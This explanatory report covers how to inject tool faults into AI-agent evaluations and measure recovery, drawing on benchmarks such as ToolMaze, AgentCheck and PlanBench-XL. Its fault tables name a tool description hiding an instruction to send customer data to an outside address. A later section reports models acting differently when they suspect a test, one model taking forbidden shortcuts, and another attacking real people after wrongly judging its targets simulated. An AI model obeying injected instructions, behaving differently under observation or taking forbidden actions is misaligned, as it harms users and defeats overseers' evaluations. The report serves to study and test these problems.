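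Only 185 of the tools work as intended. Each of these has five unreliable variants, 925 in all, whose descriptions disclose the problem, such as out-of-date data. The remaining 555 are replacements for blocked tools. A run passes only if its answer contains the correct value and the agent obtained that type of information through a valid call, so a lucky guess fails.

Without blocking, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.06% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.08%, GPT-5.4 51.90% and Llama-3.3-70B 18.96%. GPT-5.4 Mini solved only 3.07%, and more than half of its calls were invalid. The search program is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because Qwen3-8B solved none of the full tasks but 85.95% of a separate set that required just one search and one call.

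Liu and colleagues then blocked tools that the agent would need. When a search would have returned a blocked tool, the agent received one or more replacements instead:

| Type of replacement | If the agent needs a tool for refund status | Can it spot the problem before the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | The replacement returns an error | No |
| Implicit failure | It returns an impossible value, such as "tuna" | No |
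| Misleading tool | It returns the order status instead | Yes, from the description |

Every blocked task still had at least one working path. When blocking left only about one path, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 51.90% to around 30%. When the only path left was the longest one, it fell to 11.36%. The second drop reflects task length as well as the model's ability to adapt, because accuracy also falls on longer tasks when nothing is blocked.

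Implicit failures did more damage than the other two types. Agents passed the bad value from an implicit failure into a later call in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%, but they never passed on the error message from an explicit failure. Misleading tools caused little trouble and made up at most 3% of the replacement tools called by any of the four models in this analysis.

More time didn't help much either. In one experiment, the harness prompted the agent to keep exploring whenever it tried to finish with a wrong answer. Most models gained less than five percentage points from up to five such prompts, even though each prompt also revealed that the answer was wrong.

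### Tools that agents found but didn't choose

An agent in PlanBench-XL can fail because it never finds the right tool or because it finds the tool and doesn't use it. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues checked whether each call in the failed runs produced a new piece of information required for at least one valid path. The agent didn't have to follow a particular reference path.

In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures without blocking, the agent made at least one useful call, then made one that wasn't useful, and never made progress again. Most such unproductive calls in the failed runs came from choosing the wrong tool, because the agent had already found one that would have moved the task forward. This was true of 78.0% of the calls without blocking and 71.1% when tools were blocked.

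Without blocking, 74.1% of the agents' unproductive calls used a recently found tool. This alone isn't strong evidence of a bias toward recent results, because an agent usually searches for what it needs next, and there is no matching figure for successful runs. But in 44.7% of cases where a useful tool was available, the agent had found it more than two searches earlier, so a preference for recent results would have led it to overlook many good options. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool reappeared in recent search results after the run had gone off course, and the agent often still didn't call it.

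Models also ended their failed runs differently, so a developer would need to fix a different problem in each. In runs without blocking, and leaving aside formatting errors, GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its failures, even though it was told that every task had a solution. Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong value in 81.7% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 90.8%.

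### The effect of names, descriptions and list position

An agent may choose a tool because its name looks right. The needless call to `lawsuit_search` and the confusion between two music services both involved tools that resembled the right choice. These cases don't prove that the names caused the errors, since tools with similar names often do similar things. However, the low rate of calls to misleading tools in PlanBench-XL suggests that stronger models do base their choices partly on tool descriptions.

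Position in a list can also matter. It did when Li, Ning and Kong reversed a customer's list of orders, although that list contained records rather than tools.

An evaluator can measure the effect on tools by giving the agent two that do exactly the same thing. Suppose the shop adds `fetch_charge`, a copy of `get_payment`. The agent picks `get_payment` in 80% of runs when it comes first in the list and in 40% when it comes second. The effect of position is

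p(A | A first) − p(A | A second) = 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points

The agent picks `get_payment` in 60% of runs, averaged over both orders, which is 10 percentage points more than an even split. The remaining preference must come from the name or the description. To find out which, the evaluator swaps the two names, keeps the descriptions in place and runs the test again. If the agent still picks `get_payment` more often, the name is the cause.

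Both tools belong in the solution set because either one does the job. If the answer key listed only `get_payment`, the agent's score on this step would be 80% or 40%, depending on the order of the list.

In a full benchmark, the evaluator can shuffle the tools before each run, use the same set of orders for every model and report how much the scores vary. Renaming the tools takes more care, because the new names should be ordinary synonyms and must replace the old ones in the instructions and the answer key. Liu and colleagues included this kind of variation in PlanBench-XL by giving each type of information 5 to 10 names and adding suffixes such as "Pro" that don't always mean anything. Replacing names with random strings is a harder test, because it removes information that a good agent would use.

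When an agent has to search for its tools, it may prefer those that appeared in recent results. Shuffling each page of results can't test for this preference because it doesn't change when a tool appeared. The evaluator would have to pause a run just before a choice, show the useful tool again in the latest results, and compare what the agent does with and without the reminder.

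## Choosing which failures to inject and injecting them

In PlanBench-XL, silent faults hurt agents more than faults that returned error messages, so an agent's recovery score depends heavily on which faults the evaluator injects. The evaluator has to decide what fails, how visible the failure is, how long it lasts and where it occurs.

### How faults differ

An explicit fault announces itself, for example with an error code or a timeout. An implicit fault returns a normal-looking result that is wrong or incomplete. A transient fault clears when the agent retries, and a permanent one does not. Zhu and colleagues crossed these two distinctions in ToolMaze. In the refund task, the four combinations could look like this:

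| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | `get_payment` returns "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" once, then works | `get_payment` returns "410 Tool Permanently Removed" every time |
| Implicit | `convert_currency` returns −€108 once, then €108 | `convert_currency` returns −€108 every time |

An explicit fault tests how the agent reacts to a problem, while an implicit fault also tests whether it notices one. How long the fault lasts determines whether a retry is enough.

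It also matters whether the broken tool reads or writes. The agent can safely repeat a failed lookup, but if `issue_refund` times out, the refund may have gone through anyway, and a second call could pay the customer twice. The evaluator has to decide whether the failed write took effect and make the records match that decision.

A fault can sit in one of four places:

- **The interface to the model.** The model provider's service fails, so the harness has to cope before the model can do anything. A system called AgentChaos injects faults here. According to Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, they lowered first-attempt success by up to 50 percentage points.
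- **The tool description.** It names an outdated parameter, for example, or contains a hidden instruction.
- **The tool result.** The tool returns an error or a wrong value.
- **The stored state.** The records themselves are wrong, so every tool that reads them returns the same mistake.

The last two places can produce the same wrong value but require different scoring. If `get_payment` wrongly returns $210 for a $120 charge, the agent can discover the error by checking `list_transactions`. If the payment record itself contains $210, both tools return $210 and the agent cannot notice the error. An implicit fault is a fair test only if the agent can find evidence of it. In ToolMaze, that evidence is usually in the tool's response itself, such as a physically impossible value, an internal contradiction or a missing field.

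### The right response to each fault

Woo and colleagues sort explicit errors by how the agent should respond. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the call if the error message includes the right value, and stop and tell the user if it cannot fix the problem. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. The table applies the same idea to the refund task and adds implicit faults and alternative routes.

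| Fault | Type | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| `get_payment` returns 503 once | Explicit, transient | Repeat the call |
| `convert_currency` returns "429 Too Many Requests" | Explicit, transient | Wait, then repeat the call |
| `issue_refund` rejects the field `amount` and asks for `amount_eur` | Explicit, permanent | Correct the call |
| `get_payment` returns 410 | Explicit, permanent | Find the charge through the customer's account |
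| `convert_currency` returns 410 | Explicit, permanent | Stop and tell the customer |
| `convert_currency` returns −€108 once | Implicit, transient | Repeat the call and check the new amount |
| `convert_currency` uses an exchange rate dated last year | Implicit, permanent | Stop and explain that the rate is out of date |
| The description of `get_order_status` tells the agent to send customer data to an outside address | Implicit, permanent | Ignore the instruction and finish the task |
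| `get_payment` returns "403 Access Forbidden" | Explicit, permanent | **No single right response:** it depends on whether the shop allows another route to the charge |
| `get_order` finds no order 1042 | Explicit, either | **No single right response:** repeat the call or ask the customer to check the number |
| `list_transactions` returns an empty list | Implicit, either | **No single right response:** repeat the call or use `get_payment`, but don't conclude that the customer paid nothing |
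| `get_payment` and `list_transactions` return different amounts | Implicit, permanent | **No single right response:** ask the customer or pass the case to staff, but don't simply pick one |
| `issue_refund` times out | Explicit, either | **No single right response:** it depends on whether the agent can find out if the refund went through |

Benchmarks can differ in how they expect an agent to respond to the same error. ToolMaze classes a 403 (permission) error as a permanent fault and gives credit for switching to another tool if one exists. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) requires the agent to report a permission error without working around it. In the refund task, Path 2 would be reasonable if the payment service had lost its login details, but it would bypass a restriction if the shop had deliberately blocked the agent from payment data. The task's rules should specify before the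 run whether the agent may take Path 2. Where several responses are acceptable, the evaluator should list them all, along with the ones that fail.

### Drawing faults from incident records

An evaluator can invent plausible faults or take them from records of real ones. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) took theirs from records of real faults in tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They collected problem reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public projects and kept 57,240 discussion threads after filtering. GPT-4o labelled each thread with the kind of failure and its persistence. Two researchers also labelled a sample of 117 threads, and the reported agreement was high (κ = 0.93 for the kind of failure and 0.80 for persistence).

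Each combination of kind and persistence then received a weight:

weight = threads with that combination / all usable failure threads

Permanent explicit errors appeared in 9,075 of 13,824 usable threads, which gives them a weight of 65.6%. Explicit errors of any duration made up 71.2% of the failures, wrong or malformed results 19.1%, and delays or missing responses 9.7%. Of all the failures, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent (they came and went), and 0.75% were transient.

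These are shares of reported failures, and agents may encounter a different mix. Someone whose call fails once and then works has little reason to file a report, so transient faults are probably much more common than 0.75%. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat their mix of faults as a stress test.

A company with its own log of tool calls can measure how often each tool fails and how long the failures last. Error logs miss most implicit faults, however, because they don't flag wrong values. Customer complaints and later corrections to the records are better sources for finding these faults.

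Injecting faults at their natural rate would waste most of the runs. If one call in 200 fails, only about 2.5% of five-call runs meet a fault. It is cheaper to inject each fault in a fixed number of runs and apply the weights afterwards:

expected success = (1 − q) × clean success + q × Σ(wᵢ × success with fault i)

Here q is the share of real runs that meet a fault, and wᵢ is the share of those runs in which the fault is of type i. The formula assumes at most one fault per run. If an agent succeeds in 90% of clean runs and 40% of faulted runs, averaged with the weights wᵢ, and q is 2.5%, its expected success rate is 88.75%. The two separate rates are still worth reporting, because the combined rate barely reflects how much worse the agent does when it meets a fault.

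### Where to intervene

| Place | How it works | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around the tool | Code in the harness replaces the tool's result | Simple, and can target any call | The evaluator has to modify each harness |
| Proxy on MCP | A program between the agent and the tools changes the messages | Works with any agent that uses the protocol | Cannot change the records behind the tools |
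| Environment | The evaluator alters a record or switches off a service | Every tool reflects the same problem | Hard to confine to one call |
| Recorded run | The harness replays earlier results up to the fault | Holds the tools' other responses constant | The recording may stop fitting once the agent acts differently |

MCP-Injector, a proxy built by Iannillo and colleagues, sits between the agent and the real tool server and imitates each to the other, so neither needs any changes. It can return an error, delay a response by 30 seconds, never respond, or alter the response's content. The proxy adds an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call.

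AgentCheck first runs the agent with working tools and records every response under the tool's name, its arguments and the call number. It then runs the agent again, returning the recorded responses to matching calls but changing one of them to inject a fault. Calls with no match go to the live tools. A developer can add a fix, such as automatic retries, and run the agent a third time against the same fault.

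This works well for lookups, but recording a run of the refund task would issue a real refund for order 1042. If the agent took a different route in the next run, it would call `issue_refund` live on an order that had already been refunded, unless the harness had restored the start state. Mazumder and Lia recommend read-only or sandboxed servers because the recorded run makes real calls.

An evaluator can also pause right after the fault and score only the next action. Woo and colleagues did this using software that always gives the same output for the same input, so any difference came from how they presented the error. When the harness left a temporary error in the tool's result with no added explanation, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call in at most 37% of cases.

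The researchers then built a layer that restates the error in a new user message and adds a sentence of advice, such as to repeat the call. On ToolMaze's explicit faults, this raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion, though part of that gain may come from the advice. An evaluator comparing models should therefore give them all errors in the same form. If the comparison is between finished products, the evaluator should let each agent keep its own error handling, because that is part of the product.

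### The injection procedure

A wrapper or proxy can inject a fault as follows:

```
at the start of a run:
    restore the start state
    load one fault
    fault.tool = none
    fault.hits = 0

when the agent calls tool(args):
    if fault.tool is none
       and tool is in fault.group
       and args match fault.pattern:
        fault.tool = tool                # match and trigger

    active = (tool is fault.tool) and (fault.hits < fault.limit)

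    if not active:
        result = run tool(args)
    else if the fault is explicit:
        result = fault.error             # the tool does not run
    else:
        result = corrupt(run tool(args))

    if active:
        fault.hits = fault.hits + 1      # persistence
    log tool, args, active, result
    return result to the agent
```

The limit is 1 for a fault that clears on the first retry and infinite for a permanent one. In the explicit branch, the tool never runs, so a failed `issue_refund` call issues no refund. To simulate a lost confirmation, the evaluator would run the tool and then return a timeout instead of its result.

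The group in the third step is useful when a task has several valid paths. If the evaluator always breaks `get_payment`, an agent that finds the charge through the customer's account never encounters the fault, so its success shows nothing about recovery. The evaluator can instead tie the fault to the group of `get_payment` and `list_transactions`, so that whichever tool the agent calls first breaks and the other keeps working. Every agent that looks up the charge then encounters exactly one fault and still has a way to finish.

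Zhu and colleagues used this rule in ToolMaze, applying it once per branch in tasks with several separate branches. They also set the faulty responses in advance so that all models received the same ones. But the rule doesn't make the faults equally hard to recover from. An agent that loses `get_payment` needs two other calls to find the charge, while one that loses `list_transactions` needs only `get_payment`. If agents differ in which path they try first, the evaluator should report recovery separately for each broken tool.

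### Targeted, random and natural faults

The procedure above targets a chosen call. A random injector instead lets every call fail with some probability. In Gaia2, a benchmark that runs on a platform called ARE, each tool has a random probability of failure, according to Woo and colleagues. Random faults resemble an unreliable service, but they don't treat all agents alike. If calls fail independently with probability p, a run of n calls meets at least one fault with probability

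1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a fault rate of 17.5% per call, the chance of at least one fault is 62% over the five calls of Path 1 and 68% over the six calls of Path 2. An agent that checks its work with extra lookups meets more faults on average. Random faults can also occur where no recovery is possible, so the evaluator has to work out afterwards what the agent should have done.

MCP-Atlas relies on natural faults. Its tasks use production MCP servers, which return real rate limits and mismatched data formats. These faults are realistic, but an evaluator can't repeat them on demand or ensure that two agents face the same ones. Targeted faults are therefore the best choice for diagnosing and comparing agents. Random faults help estimate how an agent would cope with a service of known reliability, and natural faults show whether the injected ones left out something important.

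The 17.5% rate comes from *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), which tests agents with random timeouts, rate limits, partial responses, changed data formats and stale data. A wrapper around each tool injects the faults, and a program checks the final state. The benchmark's 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran 1,280 trials with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models. Some trials also used reworded instructions. Each model ran in two harnesses, ReAct and Reflexion. Reflexion asks the model to reflect on its failures.

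ReAct agents recovered from 38 of the 47 faults they met (81%), and Reflexion agents recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). These samples are too small to establish Gupta's conclusion that simpler designs cope better. If both designs were equally good at recovering, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 13% of the time.

Gupta also tested the faults separately, with 80 runs for each:

| Faults injected | Runs passed out of 80 |
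|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial responses only | 78 |
| Mixed | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

The paper ranks rate limits as the most harmful fault, but the rate-limit and mixed conditions differ by only two runs. Nearly every run passed, so the tasks are too easy to show which faults do more harm.

### Silent faults in AgentCheck

AgentCheck separates the kinds of fault more clearly. Its 120 scenarios cover 12 fault types, with 10 scenarios each. Four types are tool errors: a timeout, a server error, a permission denial and a changed field name. Four are bad data without an error message: a stale value, two contradictory values, an answer to a different question and an empty result. The last four are malicious content, such as an instruction to send user data to an outside address. Fixed rules decide whether the agent passes, and a model judge describes what the agent did.

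| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Malicious content (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on bad data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned 1.21 billion, the figure from the 2011 census. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five agents presented the number as current. The other two noticed and gave about 1.43 billion for 2024. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and ask readers to treat the result as a hypothesis. It agrees with the PlanBench-XL results.

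The researchers then added automatic retries to the Llama agent. Its passes rose from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10 on timeouts but stayed low on stale data, at 4 without retries and 3 with them. Passes on permission denials also rose from 3 to 10, which is suspicious because repeating a call doesn't normally grant permission. AgentCheck changes only one response, so a repeated call gets the normal result even when the fault should be permanent. An evaluator who wants to test a permission denial has to return it on every retry.

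Scores also vary somewhat between experiments. The same Llama agent passed 5 of 10 permission scenarios in the main comparison but only 3 in the baseline for the retry test, so a difference of one or two scenarios on a single fault type means little.

### MCP-Injector and runs with no working tools

Iannillo and colleagues tested their proxy on 25 tasks with two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses. They ran each combination of task, model and harness three times without the proxy, three times with the proxy installed but idle, and three times with faults drawn from the incident records, 1,350 runs in total. A model judge scored the answers. The average task-completion score was 8.08 out of 10 with the idle proxy and 3.23 with faults.

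The size of the drop is weak evidence about recovery. In most faulted runs, the proxy drew one permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every later call, whichever tool the agent chose. About two-thirds of the draws were permanent explicit errors, which left the agent with no working tool to switch to. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent, so the experiment can't measure how well agents use retries either.

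When no tool works, the agent should say so, but the judge didn't reward this. One agent explained that it couldn't reach the map search and offered to try another approach, and it received 0 on every measure. Another agent answered a question about upcoming conferences from memory after its tools failed, and it scored 9.4 for task completion.

The larger model had no measurable advantage in recovery. The researchers divided each score with faults by the matching fault-free score, and the two models kept almost the same share. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could still have a substantial advantage. The faults also left the larger model few chances to use any skill it had in finding another route. This result covers two models from one family and doesn't establish that size is irrelevant to recovery.

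The harnesses may matter more, though the evidence is borderline. Agents in LangChain, a common framework, lost less of their score than agents in the other two harnesses (p = 0.048 and 0.074). But they also met only 2.3 faults per run, compared with 8.6 in one of the other harnesses, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller loss came from better error handling or from fewer calls.

### Checks on an injected fault

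Before counting a faulted run as a test of recovery, the evaluator should check five things:

- **The fault fired.** In 55 of the 450 faulted MCP-Injector runs, it didn't. The agent called no tool in 29 of them, and an intermittent fault never triggered in the other 26. Leaving these runs out increases the drop in task completion from 60% to 67%. Both figures are useful, because agents that avoid tools may differ from the rest in other ways.
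- **It changed something that matters.** The log should contain the true result as well as the faulty one whenever the tool runs. Corrupting the customer's account number has no effect on an agent that takes Path 1, since Path 1 never uses it.
- **The task stayed solvable, or the evaluator knows that it didn't.** With the fault switched on, a script should follow the intended recovery and pass. If no path is left, the expected outcome is an unchanged database and an honest explanation.
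- **A clean run exists.** It should use the same task and harness with the injector installed but idle. An agent that also fails the clean run may simply be unable to do the task. Iannillo and colleagues found no significant difference between the idle proxy and no proxy in 18 comparisons. One combination of model and harness did score 0.27 to 0.45 points lower with the proxy, so a small effect there remains possible.
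- **The fault looks real.** The error text, field names and timing should match what the real service produces. MCP-Injector adds a label to injected responses so that logging software can recognise them, and the harness must keep that label out of the text the model reads.

### Agents that suspect a test

An unrealistic fault can confuse the agent. It can also make the agent suspect a test, and the agent may then behave differently from how it would in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied a similar situation at OpenAI, in which agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its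 success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

This evidence suggests that an agent's wrong guess about the purpose of a test matters more than its suspicion that it is being tested. An agent that meets a strange permission error might decide that the test is about security and refuse to use an acceptable alternative. The evaluator would then record a failure to recover that might never occur in the shop.

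Newer models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment built to tempt the model, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

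*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits looked inside the models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result. They also come from alignment audits, so the rate for an ordinary refund task with a broken tool could be quite different.

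Models can wrongly conclude that a situation isn't real. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, an agent that invents a refund number should fail even if it remarks that the shop is probably fake.

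An evaluator can search the agent's written reasoning for such remarks, but finding none doesn't prove the agent suspected nothing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

It is easier to test whether a fault looks real than to determine whether the agent believes it. The evaluator can mix injected responses with real ones from the shop's logs and ask a person or another model to sort them. If the sorter does much better than chance, the injected responses need to be more realistic. The evaluator can also compare how often the agent mentions being tested in clean and faulted runs. If it does so in 2% of clean runs and 20% of faulted ones, the fault is probably making it suspect a test.

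## Measuring how often and how efficiently an agent recovers

Suppose an evaluator makes `get_payment` fail permanently in 100 runs of the refund task, and the agent completes 62 of them. This success rate isn't a recovery rate, because it also depends on how well the agent does the task when every tool works and how often it called the broken tool.

### Counting only the runs that met the fault

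In this example, the log shows that the agent encountered the fault in 90 runs, and it recovered and issued the refund in 54 of them. In the other 10 runs, it found the charge through the customer's account, so it never called `get_payment`, and it succeeded in 8 of those.

recovery rate = runs that recovered / runs that met the fault = 54/90 = 0.60

Dividing recoveries by all 100 runs would give 0.54, which counts the 10 runs that had nothing to recover from as failures. Those runs can instead raise the success rate. A second agent might also recover 60% of the time but call the broken tool in only 50 of its 100 runs. It would complete 30 of those and, at the same 80% rate, 40 of the other 50. Its success rate would be 70%, although it recovers no more often than the first agent.

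A third measure compares faulted runs with clean ones:

drop = success in clean runs − success in faulted runs

If the agent completes 80% of clean runs, the drop in the example is 18 percentage points. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop for seven models on ten sets of tasks in August 2026. Each tool call had a 40% chance of failing or returning bad data, up to a limit on faults per run, and the success rate fell in 69 of the 70 comparisons. On one set of 473 retail tasks, Qwen3-4B and MiniMax-M2.5 scored about the same without faults (71.9% and 71.0%), but with faults they scored 25.2% and 61.3%.

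The drop in success rate is misleading when the clean success rate is low. On telephone support tasks, Qwen3-4B lost only 1.8 points, but its clean success rate was just 21.1%. MiniMax-M2.5 lost 20.2 points and still solved 71.1% of the tasks.

One remedy is to look only at tasks the agent can do. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, paired every faulted run with a clean run of the same task and calculated

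recovery among capable pairs = pairs in which both runs succeed / pairs in which the clean run succeeds

In the main experiment of a study published in October 2026, two small Llama models attempted 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one with a fault. They succeeded in 2,406 of the clean runs, and in 1,124 of those pairs they also succeeded with the fault. They therefore succeeded in both runs in 39.03% of all pairs, or 46.72% of the pairs in which the clean run succeeded.

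A single clean run is only a rough test of whether an agent can do a task. If an agent passes any run of a task with probability 0.5 and the fault has no effect, it will still pass only about half of the faulted runs that follow a clean pass. Evaluators can get a baseline by adding a second clean run and measuring how often agents that pass the first also pass the second.

The recovery rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts runs or faults. Lewandowska's *Beyond Success Rate* divides recoveries by the number of injected faults and accepts any plausible next step as a recovery. By that definition, an agent that handles two faults and fails on the third scores 2/3, even though the run failed.

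### The cost of recovery

Two agents with the same recovery rate can differ in how many calls they waste. For a run that met the fault, Zhu and colleagues define the cost in ToolMaze as

cost = 1 − c*/max(c, c*) if the agent completes the task, and 1 if it doesn't

Here c is the number of calls the agent makes after the first faulty response, and c* is the smallest number that would have finished the task. After `get_payment` fails, the shortest continuation takes five calls: `get_customer`, `list_transactions`, `convert_currency`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. An agent that first tries `get_payment` twice more makes seven calls, so 1 − c*/c = 1 − 5/7 ≈ 0.29. The formula counts all calls equally, so an extra lookup to confirm a suspicious amount raises the result as much as a pointless retry does.

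Zhu and colleagues average the costs over all runs, including those that never encountered the fault. Suppose the 54 recoveries in the example have a cost of about 0.29 each and the 36 failures have a cost of 1 each, for a total of 51.4. The average is 0.57 over the 90 runs that encountered the fault but 0.51 over all 100. An agent can therefore lower its average cost by avoiding the fault, even if it handles the fault no better.

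### ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues published ToolMaze in June 2026. They wrote 270 simulated tools and combined them into 400 base tasks, 100 at each of four levels:

| Level | Structure | Average calls | Average valid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One fixed sequence with no alternatives | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | One step has a substitute, which may be one tool or several | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | One group of tools can replace another group | 6.7 | 2 |
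| C4 | Several choices of the C2 and C3 kinds in one task | 11.0 | 6 |

The refund task with a broken `get_payment` resembles C2. Each base task has a clean version and one version for each of the four fault modes (explicit or implicit, transient or permanent), for 2,000 versions in all. An agent recovers if it retries after a transient fault, takes another path after a permanent one, or stops when no path is left.

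Nine models attempted the tasks, with at most 25 steps per run. The runs with injected faults used two prompts, one of which warned that tools might fail. The table gives success rates in percent, and the rates for runs with faults are averages over the four fault modes.

| Model | Clean | Faults, no warning | Faults, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 26.4 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 31.2 | 43.6 |
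| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 21.9 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 31.1 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 27.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3 | 16.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 19.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best clean score but lost the most when tools failed without warning. The average recovery rates, with the warning, show which faults did the damage:

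| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Implicit | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents' recovery rate was lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones, by 53.75 points when the fault was transient and 20.54 points when it was permanent. The paper's headline figure of 37 points is the average of these two gaps. Agents already failed to recover from most explicit permanent faults, so their rate had less room to fall, and the smaller gap doesn't mean that they are better at noticing permanent corruption. The gap may be larger in real use, because Zhu and colleagues told the language model that wrote the corrupted results to make the corruption obvious to a human or an AI.

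Averaging over the four levels hides differences in where models fail. After permanent explicit faults, with the warning, GPT-5.5 recovered in 86% of C1 runs, where the right response is to stop, but in only 5% of C3 runs, where it had to switch to another group of tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 26% of C1 runs and 35% of C3 runs.

ToolMaze's way of averaging cost can also make one model look more efficient than another when their costs are similar in the runs that met the fault. For permanent explicit faults at C2, without the warning, the average cost is 0.28 for Qwen3.5-35B and 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The published recovery rates imply that Qwen met the fault in about 62 of its 100 runs and Claude in about 94. Averaged over only those runs, the costs are 0.45 for Qwen and 0.43 for Claude. Qwen probably met fewer faults because it more often went wrong before reaching them. It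 solved 40% of the clean C2 tasks, compared with 81% for Claude.

### The effect of a warning

The warning raised every model's success on tasks with injected faults by 2 to 20 points. Besides alerting agents to possible faults, it told them to check whether returned data made sense, suggested that other combinations of tools might work, and instructed them to stop and report any step that no tool could complete. The standard prompt required agents to complete every part of the task and never mentioned stopping.

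This matters most at C1, where an agent that meets a permanent fault can succeed only by stopping. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success in those runs rose from 9% to 60% for explicit faults and from 5% to 54% for implicit ones. These are only two of the 16 combinations of level and fault, but they account for about 6 of the 20 percentage points that Gemini gained overall. The warning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 with faults it could handle without permission to stop. Claude's success after transient explicit errors rose from 49.0% to 75.5%, close to its clean score.

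Recovery advice doesn't always help. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents in an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for managing code, and compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder. Advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points in the three main comparisons, though the last two are inconclusive because of missing results. ToolMaze has no neutral reminder, so any extra instruction might have produced some of its gain. Woo and colleagues found that the form in which the harness delivers an error can also matter, so reports of a recovery rate should include the prompt and error text used.

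### Recovery and model size

Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly than basic ability as models grow. They fitted straight lines to the results of their six open-weight models, with size on a logarithmic scale. For every tenfold increase in size, clean success rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points.

The data cover six models from four developers, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. The cleanest comparison is between the two Qwen3.5 models, one of which is 11 times as large as the other. Without the warning, clean success was 41.5% for the smaller model and 42.0% for the larger, and average recovery was 29.5% and 29.6%. In the results reported with the warning, clean success differed by 6.5 points and recovery by 3.2. Both differences in clean success are well below what the fitted slope predicts. The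 slope for recovery is also based on an average that includes implicit faults, from which most of these models recovered so rarely that small improvements would barely show.

A second check, using results from Bench2Robust, suggests that the fixed ratio of 3.66 is specific to the models and tasks in ToolMaze. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-235B, clean success on τ²-bench's retail tasks rose by 16.7 points and faulted success by 24.6. On the Berkeley tasks, clean success rose by 33.5 points and faulted success by only 11.5. Of the ten sets, faulted success rose more than clean success on the four retail sets and less on the other six. The comparison is inexact because Bench2Robust reports success rates rather than recovery rates, and Chen and colleagues caution that their models differ in more than size.

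### Newer models

The models in ToolMaze date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Results for later models vary widely with the test. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) restarted three GPT-5.6 models from 12 points at which earlier agents had failed a command-line task. The possible responses were to retry, verify the current result or replace the agent. The researchers used some runs to pick the best response and others to score it. With one run per response, the success rate was 1.4% for Luna, 4.5% for Terra and 8.3% for Sol.

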